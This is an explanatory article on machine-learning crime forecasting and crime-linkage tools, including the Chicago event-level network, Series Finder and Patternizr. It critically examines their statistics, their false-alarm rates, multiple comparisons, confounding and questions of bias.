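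Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020), in *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, tested a random forest of 500 decision trees on robberies in Dallas. They divided the city into more than 217,000 cells of 200 by 200 feet and gave the forest data on nearby businesses and other places, on residents, and on each cell's location. They compared its long-term forecasts with those of three other methods: risk terrain modeling, a smoothed density map of past robberies, and a count of past robberies in each cell. The forest did much better than the first two on several measures of accuracy, but only slightly better than the count.

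The comparison was reasonably fair to risk terrain modeling, because the researchers used a version that included data on residents, which made it much more accurate. It still performed worse than the random forest. The random forest may have had a small advantage over any real forecast, because some of the data on businesses was newer than the robberies. Wheeler and Steenbeek don't think this mattered much, since zoning in Dallas has changed little.

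They also trained a forest on only the map coordinates of each cell, and its forecasts were still excellent, though not as good as the full model's. The forest split repeatedly on the two coordinates, which in effect drew boxes around the places where robberies were common. This result makes the full model harder to interpret. The distance to the nearest liquor store partly identifies where a cell is, so the full model may use it as a rough indicator of location even if liquor stores have nothing to do with the robberies.

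Wheeler and Steenbeek use summary methods to estimate how much each feature contributed to a cell's score, but they warn against treating the contributions as causes. They also suggest that models like theirs could forecast crime in "what-if" scenarios. This is harder to justify, because a lower forecast for a block whose liquor store has closed is right only if the store was causing robberies, and their random forest can't show that it was.

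The Newark comparison by Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana covers more models and five types of crime. It combines monthly records from 2020 to 2023, in cells 1,000 feet wide, with data on businesses, residents and the weather. The table shows the AUC for burglary and for serious violence (aggravated assault and homicide). The last column shows the precision for serious violence when each model flagged a tenth of all cases. The base rate was 9%.

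| Model | Data used | AUC, burglary | AUC, serious violence | Precision, serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month average | Past crime in the cell | 0.66 | 0.64 | 17% |
| Risk terrain model | Nearby places | 0.75 | 0.77 | 26% |
| Density model | Past crime in and around the cell, plus a baseline for each census tract | 0.80 | 0.80 | 29% |
| Regression with ten features | All | 0.82 | 0.84 | 30% |
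| Boosted trees | All | 0.83 | 0.85 | 34% |

Six months of past crime from a single small cell predicts future crime poorly here, because most cells have few or no crimes to count. Adding crime from nearby cells and the average crime level for each census tract improves the forecast a lot. Data on businesses, residents and weather, together with the more flexible model, improve it only slightly more. Boosted trees beat the density model by 0.01 to 0.05 AUC across the five types of crime. For serious violence, this means about five more correct flags in every hundred. A police force might find that worthwhile, but two-thirds of the flags would still be wrong.

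Models that use only past crime are hard to improve on because past crime already reflects much of what the other data describes. If a bar has attracted fights for ten years, those fights are in the police records even if the analyst has no list of bars. A winning entry in the US Justice Department's 2017 crime forecasting contest, by Mohler and Porter, was a random forest that used only earlier crime counts from Portland, Oregon. Data on surroundings should help more when the crime records cover a short period or when something has changed, such as a new bar opening.

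The Newark results also suggest that much of the complexity is unnecessary. The regression with ten features is nearly as accurate as the boosted trees, and a person can read all ten weights. The same study includes an even simpler model, a scorecard with eight lines. It gives one point each for things like high crime nearby or an auto repair shop, two points for being in a particular census tract, and five points for being one of two particular grid cells. Anyone can add up the points, but the five points only show that those two cells have had a lot of violence and don't explain why.

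### Deep networks

A deep network passes its inputs through several layers of calculations. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the network can learn its own combinations of features, including patterns across many cells and days. The individual weights don't represent specific features, such as distance to a bar.

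Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, used a type of network first designed to forecast rain from radar images. They treated crime in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia as a kind of video. Each frame is a map of one half-day, divided into cells about 450 meters wide, and the network predicts the next frame. An ordinary color video has three values for each point, for red, green and blue. Here each cell has 39:

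- one value for whether police recorded a burglary, car theft, assault, robbery or homicide there
- 12 values from phone location data, showing how many people visited shops, restaurants, schools and other kinds of places, and how varied those places were
- 26 census values, such as age, income, race, education and marital status

The data runs from 2019 to 2023, and the researchers kept the latest tenth for testing. A forecast for one 16-by-16 block of cells, based on the previous 14 days, uses about 280,000 input numbers. The published layer sizes imply that the network has roughly 180,000 weights, so nobody could retrace such a forecast by hand.

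With all three datasets, the network's sensitivity was above 65% in every city, but its precision was below 10%, so more than nine in ten flags were wrong. The task is very hard because 98% to 99% of cells have no recorded crime in a given half-day. But the test was still easier than real use, because the researchers left out areas and periods with hardly any crime.

Precision rises to about 50% if a flag also counts as correct when the crime happened in an adjoining cell. The researchers argue that an officer could walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes. But each flag then covers up to nine cells, or 0.7 square miles, and a correct forecast is much less impressive for an area that large.

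Albors Zumel and colleagues measured what each dataset contributed by retraining the network without it. The table shows how much precision improved when they added phone data to crime and census data, and when they added census data to crime and phone data. They tested networks that used data from the previous 14 days and networks that used data from the previous two days.

| City | Phone data, 14 days | Census data, 14 days | Phone data, 2 days | Census data, 2 days |
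|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 2.7% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| Chicago | 2.5% | 5.6% | 6.9% | 14.2% |
| Los Angeles | 3.2% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Philadelphia | 1.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 6.4% |

These must be relative changes, since precision never reached 10%. If precision was 8% in Baltimore without phone data, a gain of 2.7% would raise it to 8.2%, or about two more correct flags per thousand. Sensitivity usually fell slightly. Five years of location data from a company that tracks 100 million phones therefore made only a small difference once the network had crime and census data.

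The percentages also don't show how much the two datasets together improved on crime records alone. The researchers report that crime records alone gave the worst results overall, but this was a weak baseline. The network had at most 14 days of history, a period in which most cells have little or no crime, and it had no long-run count for each cell. Census data may have helped mainly by indicating which neighborhoods usually have more crime, which several years of police records would show directly. The larger gains with two days of history fit this explanation, because a substitute for past crime data should help more when the network has less of that data.

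None of the researchers' comparison models fills this gap. They tested a logistic regression, a random forest and a simpler network. They left out self-exciting models because, they argued, a fair comparison would have required a more advanced version of their own network. The random forest came last in most tests, although it succeeded in Dallas. This may be partly because the study flagged a cell only if its score was above 0.5, and a random forest seldom gives a rare event such a high score.

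The authors don't recommend using the forecasts to direct patrols. They warn that so many false alarms could lead to overpolicing in some areas, and they describe the work as a contribution to theory and methods.

Researchers also use deep networks to apply what a model learns in one city to others. This is difficult because police departments classify crimes differently, so one city's "larceny" may be another's "theft". Karimova, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks*, addressed the problem with a model for New York and Chicago. They used Wikipedia to build a map that links 3,068 crime types, laws and related objects. A small network takes a crime type's position on this map and produces weights for the main forecasting network. Types that are close together, such as larceny and theft, get similar weights, so records of one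 can improve forecasts of the other.

The added dataset in this case, the Wikipedia map, describes the meaning of crime categories and contains nothing about streets or residents. The model's only other data are daily counts of past crimes in cells three kilometers wide. Its forecasts were off by an average of 0.44 crimes per cell per day in New York and 0.52 in Chicago. For each type of crime, its error was 2% to 16% lower than that of the best of a dozen rival models. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia map with general-purpose data on word meanings, the errors grew, especially for robbery and assault.

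It's hard to tell how good an error of 0.44 is. New York's data has about 44 burglaries a day for the whole city, so many cells have none on a given day, and even a crude forecast would often be off by less than one. Karimova and colleagues compared the model only with other neural networks, not with a simple average of past counts.

The test also doesn't show that the model works in other cities. The researchers trained it on earlier records from New York and Chicago and tested it on later records from the same two cities. A police department with few records of its own would want to know how well the model works in a city it wasn't trained on, but the researchers leave that to future work.

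## How a model tests billions of possible links, and how chance links get through

Most of the models described so far assume that a crime matters mainly for the places around it. Huang, Rotaru and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias* (2022). Their program compared the crime record of each part of Chicago with that of every other part, looking for cases where crime in one place helped to predict crime in another up to 60 days later. The search covered about 2.6 billion candidate links, which would take a person about 4,900 years to read at one a minute, day and night.

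### How the Chicago network works

The only input is the city's public log of recorded crimes and arrests. The researchers divided the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across, roughly two blocks by two, and dropped those where police recorded crime on fewer than 5% of days, which left 2,205 tiles. For each tile, they made daily series of ones and zeros, where a one means at least one event that day. The series cover violent crime (homicide, assault and battery), property crime (burglary, theft and car theft) and arrests. The researchers report 3,826 series for the two kinds of crime, fewer than two per tile, perhaps because some tiles had too little crime of one kind.

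The program then takes one series as the source, another as the target, and a delay, say 30 days. It fits a small probabilistic machine that reads the source's ones and zeros day by day and moves between a few states. Each state gives a probability of an event at the target 30 days later. One machine shown in the study has four states. Three give a probability of 11% to 16%, and the fourth gives 42%.

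The program builds these machines by counting. Suppose the source had crimes on two consecutive days 50 times in three years, and the target had a crime 30 days after ten of those. The program then estimates a 20% chance of a crime in the target 30 days after that pattern. It repeats this for many short patterns and assigns patterns with nearly the same chance to the same state.

Each finished machine gets a score, γ:

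γ = 1 − (uncertainty about the target when the source is known) ÷ (uncertainty about the target without it)

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when the odds are 50-50. Suppose the source and the target each have a crime on 10% of days, and the target's chance of a crime is 18% after a crime at the source and 9.1% otherwise. Knowing whether the source had a crime lowers the target's entropy from 0.469 to 0.464 bits, so γ, the share of uncertainty removed, is about 0.01, or 1%. Huang and colleagues used 0.01 as the cutoff for a useful link in Chicago.

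According to the study's main text, the program keeps a link if the source predicts the target better than the target's own past does, a test known as Granger causality. But the pseudocode that Huang and colleagues published sets a weaker test, because it calculates γ without modeling the target's own past. An earlier version of the paper, Li, Huang and colleagues (2019), *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism*, explains that the comparison is with the target's average rate. A source can therefore qualify even if it adds no information beyond the target's own past. The program also tests each series as a source for itself, so a tile's own past can still contribute to the forecast.

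In the last step, a standard regression program learns a weight for each link that was kept and combines the weighted links into a risk score for each target. The researchers trained the network on data from 2014 to 2016 and tested it on data from 2017.

The figure of 2.6 billion is an upper limit. With three series for each of the 2,205 tiles there are 6,615 series, and

6,615 sources × 6,615 targets × 61 delays = 2,669,251,725.

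With only the 3,826 crime series, the total would be about 893 million. The researchers report that 61,650,000 links reached the cutoff, or 2.3% of the upper limit. Reading them at one a minute, without a break, would take 117 years. They average about 9,300 for each of the 6,615 series, and the training record covers only 1,096 days.

### Multiple comparisons

A statistical test usually produces a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data. Researchers often accept a pattern if its p-value is below 5%. This works reasonably well for a single test, but if a program ran 2.6 billion tests and there were no real links, about 130 million would still pass. The Chicago study selected links by γ, not by p-value, so this figure only illustrates the problem.

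A γ cutoff still lets some chance links through. If the two tiles above, with crimes on 10% of days, were unrelated, γ calculated over 1,096 days would have about a 0.8% chance of reaching 0.01 or higher. At that rate, 2.6 billion unrelated pairs would produce about 20 million links. This estimate is rough because the real machines can have more states and the tiles have different crime rates. The published pseudocode includes no significance test or correction for the number of links, so it doesn't estimate how many of the 61.65 million links are there by chance.

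The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2.6 billion tests, 5% becomes about 0.000000002%. The chance of accepting any false link is then at most 5%, but the program will miss most real but weak links. In the example above, a link would pass only if a crime at the source raised the chance of one at the target from 10% to over 30%.

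The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted links that are false. The program ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the false share the analyst will tolerate. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts everything up to that point. Here is an invented example with ten tests and a tolerance of 5%:

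| Rank | p-value | Passes 5% threshold | Passes Bonferroni (0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | yes | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | yes | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | yes | no | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | yes | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | yes | no | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | yes | no | 0.030 | no |
| 7–10 | above 0.05 | no | no | 0.035–0.050 | no |

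Six links pass without a correction. The Bonferroni correction leaves two, and controlling the false discovery rate leaves four. The second method would still allow about three million false links in a set of 61.65 million, and nobody would know which ones they were.

The held-out test offers some protection against chance links, which shouldn't recur in 2017, so a network made up mostly of them would forecast badly. But the test scores the combined forecast, which can be good even if many of the individual links are wrong. *Negative-binomial ensemble filtering for discrete-time Hawkes network reconstruction* (Santitissadeekorn, 2026) shows this with simulated events, where the true links are known. Partway through the simulation, two new links appeared, with strengths of 0.191 and 0.185. One version of the method estimated them at 0.190 and 0.177, and another at only 0.106 and 0.105. The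 two versions forecast the next day's counts almost equally well, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed that one of the networks was wrong.

### Neighboring places and shared causes

Significance tests usually assume that each observation adds new information, but neighboring places tend to resemble each other. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) notes that adjoining census tracts share a labor market, a local government and many things that nobody has measured. If a model's forecast is too low for one tract, it will probably be too low for the next. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) explains that standard formulas that ignore this understate the uncertainty. Too many patterns then pass the tests.

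The effect can be large. *Kriging for large datasets via penalized neighbor selection* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as N correlated ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two tiles. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 tiles are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Correlation between days reduces the amount of independent data in a similar way. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a formula by which a record of 1,096 days is equivalent to about 110 independent days if the correlation between days fades over about five days.

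Better formulas can allow for this, but they can't remove links that come from a shared cause. Imagine two nightlife districts at opposite ends of a city. Each has a violent crime on 30% of Fridays and Saturdays and on 5% of other days, and nothing that happens in one affects the other. Seven days after a crime in the first district, the chance of one in the second is 23%. Seven days after a day without a crime, it is 11%. The chances differ because a crime in the first district makes it more likely that the day was a Friday or Saturday, and a week later it is the same day of the week. The γ for this link is about 0.016, well above the Chicago cutoff.

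This link would also pass a held-out test, because the following year has Fridays too. It would fail the Bonferroni correction with three years of data but pass with a little over ten. More data helps remove chance links, but it makes links from shared causes look more certain.

Weather, school holidays and paydays can have the same effect. This problem is well known in other fields. In *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, Elvira (2026) gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. A researcher who measures only heart rate and blood pressure may find that one predicts the other and wrongly conclude that the first causes the second. Elvira warns that tests on two series at a time are especially prone to this error, and the first step of the Chicago method uses such tests.

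Tests on two series can also mistake an indirect link for a direct one. If burglars move from district A to district B and then to district C, a test on A and C alone will show a link between them. Including B in the test fixes this, according to *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025). But including a series can also create a false link between two unrelated series that both affect it. Tests also can't adjust for the weather if the data contains only crimes.

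Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce a given link. *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales* (2026) did this for brain and heart signals. A hidden cause no stronger than breathing could have produced about half of the stable links between them during sleep. A similar calculation for crime could compare the hidden cause with the weather or the day of the week.

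Santitissadeekorn also applied the method tested in simulation to 143,159 real property crimes in 16 areas of Chicago from 2021 to 2024. Crime rose and fell together in all the areas, with an August peak 52% above the February low. Without a separate term for the season, the model can follow this cycle only through the links between areas. Leaving the term out made forecasts too low in summer and too high in winter but hardly changed the network, so the shared season did little to distort the links, at least in this case.

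Other results from the same data also call for caution. When Santitissadeekorn started the model with different assumptions about the total strength of the links, the final totals stayed far apart, so the data provided little information about how much areas affect each other. It provided more about which links were strongest. Seven of the top ten joined areas that share a boundary, although only 25% of all pairs do and the model wasn't given a map. But those ten links were only slightly stronger than the rest.

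Huang and colleagues describe a very different pattern, in which useful links often span several miles, up to about six. Co-author James Evans, a sociologist, argues in the University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance* that train lines, bus routes and social ties connect distant parts of a city. That may be right, but a shared calendar would also produce long links, because the day of the week is the same across the city. The researchers note that their forecasts reproduce the weekly rhythm of crime, although they didn't build one into the model. Links that mainly reflect the day of the week would have that effect.

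### What the scores mean

The network's average AUC in Chicago was 0.87 for both violent and property crime, and 0.90 when the researchers ignored the type of crime. They calculated the AUC separately for each tile, so it measures the chance that the network ranks a day with a crime in that tile above a day without one. Differences in crime levels between blocks don't raise the score, which makes 0.87 a better result than it would be in most of the studies described earlier.

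However, a forecast counted as correct if the crime came within a day of the predicted date. The simple comparison models used only the previous five or ten days of a single series, so the results don't show how well a forecast based only on weekday and season would score. The length of the test is also unclear, because the study's text describes a full year but its table of test periods ends on April 11, 2017.

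Press coverage presented the AUC as accuracy. The university's announcement says the model predicts crime with "about 90% accuracy", and *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities* (Jany, 2022) repeats the figure in the Los Angeles Times. Accuracy normally means the share of all answers that are right. The study also reports this share, which was 0.93 for property crime in Chicago. But police recorded property crime on only 7% of tile-days (one tile on one day), so a program that always predicted "no event" would also score 0.93. For violent crime, the model scored 0.94, and the program that always predicted "no event" would score 0.92.

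Precision, the share of flags that are right, was 0.43 for property crime and 0.46 for violent crime at the best cutoff, so more than half of the flags were wrong. A police force that wanted to catch most crimes would have to accept a lower figure. The study reports that at a sensitivity of 80%, the specificity for property crime was 0.68. For 1,000 tile-days, this means:

| | Property crime | No property crime | Total |
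|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 298 | 354 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 632 | 646 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About one flag in six is correct. The study also reports a sensitivity of 78% with a false alarm rate below 20%, which would give about 55 correct flags and up to 186 wrong ones. Precision would be higher if a crime on the day before or after also counted. If crimes fall independently from day to day, about a fifth of three-day periods would include one, and precision would be about 38%, but each flag would then cover three days instead of one.

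These figures apply only to the 2,205 busier tiles, which cover about 76 square miles, roughly a third of Chicago. In a quiet tile with crime on 1% of days, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 2.5%.

Police can patrol only a small part of a city, so the study also reports two scores for hot spots. One is the predictive accuracy index, which studies of risk terrain modeling also use. The other is the prediction efficiency index, which divides the accuracy index by its highest possible value. If the flagged 1% of a city has 20% of the crimes, and the best possible 1% would have had 25%, the efficiency is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8.

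The network's efficiency was close to 1 in several cities, but the study defines the maximum as the highest value the same algorithm could achieve, so a score near 1 doesn't necessarily mean the flagged tiles were the worst in the city. Both indexes also add up crimes over the whole forecast period of up to 100 days, so a model can score well mostly by finding places where crime persists, which a simple count of past crimes can do fairly well.

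Huang and colleagues used these indexes to compare their network with entries to the US Justice Department's 2017 forecasting contest. Contestants had to predict crime in Portland, Oregon, from March to May 2017 before it happened. The network beat the best entry in 119 of 120 categories, but the researchers ran it years later, when the results were public. They also chose the tile size and time step that gave the best performance in each city. If any of that tuning used the contest months, the network had an advantage no contestant could have had. Trying several settings and reporting the best is another form of multiple comparison, and it can inflate a score even if each test is sound.

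### Transparency and unequal enforcement

The researchers argue that their network is easier to examine than deep learning. Anyone can look up a link and see its source, its target, the delay and the few states of the machine that connects them. *Watching the Watchers*, an article promoting the study, adds that the data is public, the code is open and nobody chooses features by hand, which removes one source of human bias. It says anyone with a moderately powerful computer could repeat the work.

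The open code and data are an advantage over the secret products that police often buy. But fitting the Chicago links took about 200,000 core-hours, which would keep a 28-core computer busy for ten months. People also made choices that affect the result, such as the size of the tiles, the types of crime and the cutoff for γ. Although a person can read any one link, a forecast may combine thousands of them.

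The researchers also claim that the network can expose unequal policing. To simulate a 10% rise in crime, they changed randomly chosen zeros in the crime series to ones and looked at the arrests the network predicted for a week later. Predicted arrests rose by 15% to 18% in some tiles, mostly in wealthy neighborhoods, and fell by about 36% in the others. The researchers concluded that when crime rises, police shift their efforts from poor areas to wealthy ones.

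The simulation alone can't establish this conclusion. The network has no data on where officers were, and its links are predictive, as the researchers acknowledge, so they don't show what would happen if crime actually rose. Adding crimes on random days may also distort the forecasts. If a machine has learned to recognize weekends by their crimes, extra crimes on Tuesdays will make its forecasts worse for reasons unrelated to the police.

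The paper's history shows how much room its results leave for interpretation. In the simulations, more property crime led to less violent crime. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues took this as support for "broken windows" policing, the theory that cracking down on minor offenses prevents serious ones. They reasoned that stricter policing adds property crimes to the records, much as their simulation did. The 2022 version reports the same number of useful links and the same changes in arrests, but drops this argument and warns that sending more police into Black and Latino neighborhoods could do harm.

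The researchers also looked for unequal enforcement in the raw data, without the network. Between February and the summer, recorded crime rose by similar percentages in rich and poor areas of Chicago. Arrests per crime rose in the rich areas, relative to the city average, and fell in the others. This is better evidence than the simulation because it describes what police did, but it doesn't establish why arrest rates changed. The rich areas include downtown districts like the Loop, where summer crowds may change the kinds of crime that occur and how easily police can make an arrest.

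Other critics were more concerned about how police would use the forecasts. In *Algorithm reignites debate on crime prediction* (Wray, 2022), law professor Vincent Southerland predicts that departments would use the tool to decide where to send officers, adding to over-policing in communities of color. Linguist Emily Bender notes that wage theft and financial fraud typically get less attention than the crimes in such models. In *The promises and perils of crime prediction* (2022), Papachristos accepts that the tool predicts crime more accurately but warns that it could do more harm than good if misused.

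Ishanu Chattopadhyay, who led the study, concedes that the algorithm can't detect when heavy policing has raised the recorded crime rate. Chattopadhyay told the university that the model's accuracy doesn't justify police using it to swarm neighborhoods, but also told Wray that some deployments might follow within a year.

### The Vilnius version

*Interpretable Weekly Crime Risk Forecasting for Vilnius Using Granger Networks* (2026) adapts the method to Lithuania's capital. It forecasts crime a week ahead, using police records from 2019 to 2024 and tiles 300 meters wide, about the same size as Chicago's. The average AUC was 0.755 for property crime and 0.793 for violent crime, lower than Chicago's scores but 9 and 19 percentage points higher than the study's baseline.

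The two tests measure different things. The Vilnius study held out 16% of its data by location and tested the network on tiles it hadn't trained on. This kind of test is useful for a city that wants forecasts for places with little history. But a held-out tile has the same weather and holidays as the tiles around it, and sometimes the same burglars. If the training data covers the same weeks as the test, the network can benefit from those similarities in a way it couldn't when forecasting a future week.

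The study calls the network "interpretable by design" because officials can inspect the links to see why it issued a warning. They can see which tiles contributed to the forecast, but a link between two tiles looks the same whether burglars travel between them or both tiles are busy on Fridays.

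## How models link one crime to another

Crime linkage means determining whether the same person committed different crimes, which a statistical link between two parts of a city doesn't show. *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* (Porter, 2014) calls the basic task, which compares two crimes, pairwise case linkage. DNA or fingerprints can establish a link with near certainty, but many offenders leave neither, so analysts compare how, where and when the crimes took place.

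When a link is correct, detectives can combine evidence, such as a description of the suspect from one burglary and a partial license plate from another, but a wrong link can send them after the wrong person. *Linking serial sexual offences* (Woodhams, Tonkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that some courts in South Africa, Canada and the United States have admitted linkage analysis as evidence, while others have excluded it over doubts about its reliability.

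The comparison works only if offenders behave consistently from one crime to the next and differently from other offenders. A burglar who always breaks in on weekday afternoons is consistent, but so many other burglars do the same that the habit barely helps identify his crimes.

### From two reports to one row

The training table for a linkage model has one row for each pair of crimes. The features describe how alike the two crimes are, and the label is whether police have linked them. Here is an invented pair of burglaries:

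| | First burglary | Second burglary | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Elm Street | Oak Street | 0.6 miles apart |
| Time | Tuesday, 1:30 p.m. | Next Monday, 1–3 p.m. | 6 days apart, similar hour |
| Resident | At home | At home | Match on a rare value |
| Way in | Unlocked rear door | Unlocked window | Partial match |
| Suspect | One, 180 pounds | One, 170 pounds | 10 pounds apart |
| Wording | "gas company vest" | "vest with gas logo" | Two words in common |

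Some of these comparisons take several steps. Chohlas-Wood and Levine developed a program called Patternizr for the New York police and describe how it works in *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns* (2019). If a burglary happened at an unknown time between 1 and 3 p.m., Patternizr makes the comparison for ten evenly spaced times in that window and averages the results. If a crime has several suspects, nobody knows which descriptions in the two reports refer to the same person, so the program compares each suspect with the closest one in the other report. For suspects weighing 140, 180 and 220 pounds in one report and 150 and 215 in the other, the differences are 10, 30 and 5 pounds. For the text of robbery and theft reports, Patternizr counts the words in each report, gives more weight to words that few reports contain, and compares the weighted counts.

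Rare values also count for more in features with fixed categories, such as the type of premises. If two crimes don't match on such a feature, their similarity is 0. If they do match, it is

similarity = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)].

N is the number of crimes in the file and n is the number with a particular value. The sum covers the value on which the two crimes match and every other value at least as rare. Suppose the resident was at home in 100 of 1,000 burglaries and out in the other 900. Two burglaries with the resident at home get a similarity of 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. Two with the resident out get 1 − 0.82, or 0.18. About 81% of all pairs match on an absent resident, so that match is weak evidence of a shared offender. Record linkage likewise gives more weight to a matching birth date than to a matching sex.

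The details that make a crime unusual can be the hardest to record reliably. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of how well people agree when they enter the same violent crimes into a database. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.62 for the general class of weapon but only 0.19 to 0.34 for the specific weapon. A match on an unusual weapon would get a high similarity score even though someone may have entered the weapon wrongly.

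### Series Finder

Police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked MIT researchers in 2012 for help detecting crime patterns (City of Cambridge, 2013). The result was Series Finder, which *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2013) tests on burglaries. An analyst gives the program a few crimes, called seeds, that seem to belong together. The program then looks for more crimes by the same offender, usually among those within a year of the seeds, and adds them one at a time.

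Burglars differ in which of their habits stay constant, so Series Finder uses two weights for each feature. The general weight, λ, reflects how useful the feature was in past series. The specific weight, η, reflects how alike the crimes already in this series are on that feature. With s as the similarity of two crimes on one feature, their overall similarity is

Σ ληs ÷ Σ λη.

Suppose the model uses only two features, nearness with a general weight of 0.6 and way of entry with 0.4. The seeds are far apart (η = 0.2), but in each one the burglar removed a window pane (η = 0.9). Multiplying each general weight by its η gives 0.12 for nearness and 0.36 for entry, so entry has three-quarters of the total weight. A candidate with a similarity of 0.3 on nearness and 0.9 on entry scores 0.75. With the general weights alone, it would score 0.54.

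The program adds the candidate most similar to the series, recalculates the specific weights, and searches again. It stops when the crimes in the series become too unlike one another. One setting controls whether a new crime has to resemble the whole series or only a few crimes in it. Requiring only a few matches can help the program follow a burglar who starts by forcing doors with his shoulder and later brings a crowbar. But, as in record linkage, one wrong addition can bring in others that resemble it.

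In *Detecting Patterns of Crime with Series Finder*, Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2013) used 4,855 burglaries from 1997 to 2006 and 51 series that Cambridge's analysts had put together by hand. They report that their program, trained on 35 series and tested on the other 16, did substantially better than six versions of standard grouping methods. Those methods used weights that detectives had chosen from experience, so part of the gain may come from learning the weights from data. Results also improved when the program started with three or four seeds instead of two.

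The police analysts then reviewed the program's output for nine series. It had added 67 crimes to the seeds, and the analysts accepted 61, including nine they had not previously connected to the series. They also agreed that eight crimes in their original series didn't belong there. The program had wrongly left out three others. These are good results, but the analysts judged the crimes after seeing the program's suggestions, and its training data had included the same nine series. A conviction or a DNA match would have been stronger confirmation.

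One of the eight removed crimes had been part of a 2004 series of apartment burglaries and included a description of a Black man. The only other description in the series was of a white man. Wang and colleagues conclude that the burglar was white. That is a lot to infer from one description, but leaving the crime in the series could have sent police looking for the wrong person.

In 2013 the head of Cambridge's crime analysis unit still spoke of daily use as a possibility. *Finding Patterns with a Rotten Core* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) describes a later method by the same team. The method searches the whole file, without seeds, for small groups of very similar crimes and merges them into longer series.

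### Patternizr

New York's police have used a program called Patternizr since December 2016. When an analyst opens a crime report and runs Patternizr, it lists the most similar crimes on file, ten at a time. The analyst reads those reports and decides which crimes belong to the same series. The department calls such a series a pattern, and specialist units must approve it before it becomes official.

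Patternizr has separate models for burglary, robbery and grand larceny (theft of more valuable property). Each is a random forest, which can give a feature more or less importance depending on the other features. For example, distance should count differently for pickpocketing and shoplifting, because a pickpocket may work a single corner while a shoplifter may travel across the city. Of the 39 listed features, eight describe location, seven describe date and time, nine describe categories such as weapon and premises, five describe the people involved, and ten describe the wording of reports.

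The training data contained about 10,000 series from 2006 to 2015 for each type of crime. Investigators had identified some by hand. The others were sets of similar crimes for which police had arrested the same person within two days.

Only about 8 in 100 million possible burglary pairs were known links. Other figures in the paper imply a rate several times higher, perhaps because this one leaves out links that came only from arrests, but links are extremely rare either way. A fixed cutoff would therefore probably flag mostly unrelated crimes. A ranked list avoids this because the analyst can start with the best candidates and stop at any point.

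Linked crimes are rare, which also complicated the training. Two burglaries picked at random are usually miles and years apart, so a forest trained on random unlinked pairs would learn little except that linked crimes are close in space and time. Chohlas-Wood and Levine therefore included extra unlinked pairs that were close in space or time. They adjusted the mix until the forest gave other features about as much importance as distance and time, so the relative importance of the features is partly their choice.

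Because of this, an analyst who reads the scores, which run from 0 to 1, as probabilities could overestimate the chance that two crimes are linked. In building the training data, the developers kept every known link but only about 2% of the unlinked pairs within 3,500 feet of each other. Even if a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of a link in that data, the real chance would be about 2% for two nearby crimes and lower still for most distant ones.

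To test the program, the developers held out 150 official series for each type of crime, picked one crime from each as the starting point, and checked where the others ranked:

| | All related crimes ranked first | At least one in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% | 82% |
| Robbery | 26% | 78% |
| Grand larceny | 27% | 76% |

Patternizr fully rebuilt about a third of the series and at least partly rebuilt about four-fifths. Ten reports picked at random from a file of 200,000 would almost never include a match. The program usually beat a simple search of recent crimes in the same precinct, even though the test used only series within one precinct, where the simple search works best. Analysts still have to read many wrong suggestions, because series in the training data averaged about three crimes. A search that starts from one of three crimes can find only two others, so at least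 eight of the top ten results must be wrong.

### Race and its proxies

Chohlas-Wood and Levine withheld the suspect's race and gender from the models. Other features can reveal the same information; in a segregated city, for example, an address can be a good proxy for race. The researchers therefore also left out whether two crimes happened in the same precinct, and gave the location of each pair only as a square on a grid. The squares are more than nine miles wide, and about 11 cover the city.

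Some possible proxies remain. The models can still use the exact distance between two crimes and how common crime is around each one, which may differ between neighborhoods with different populations. They also use the text of the reports, and the paper doesn't mention removing racial descriptions from it.

To check for bias, the developers scored 5 to 10 million pairs for each type of crime. They compared how often suspects of each race appeared in pairs scoring above 0.5 and in random pairs. No race appeared significantly more often in the high-scoring pairs.

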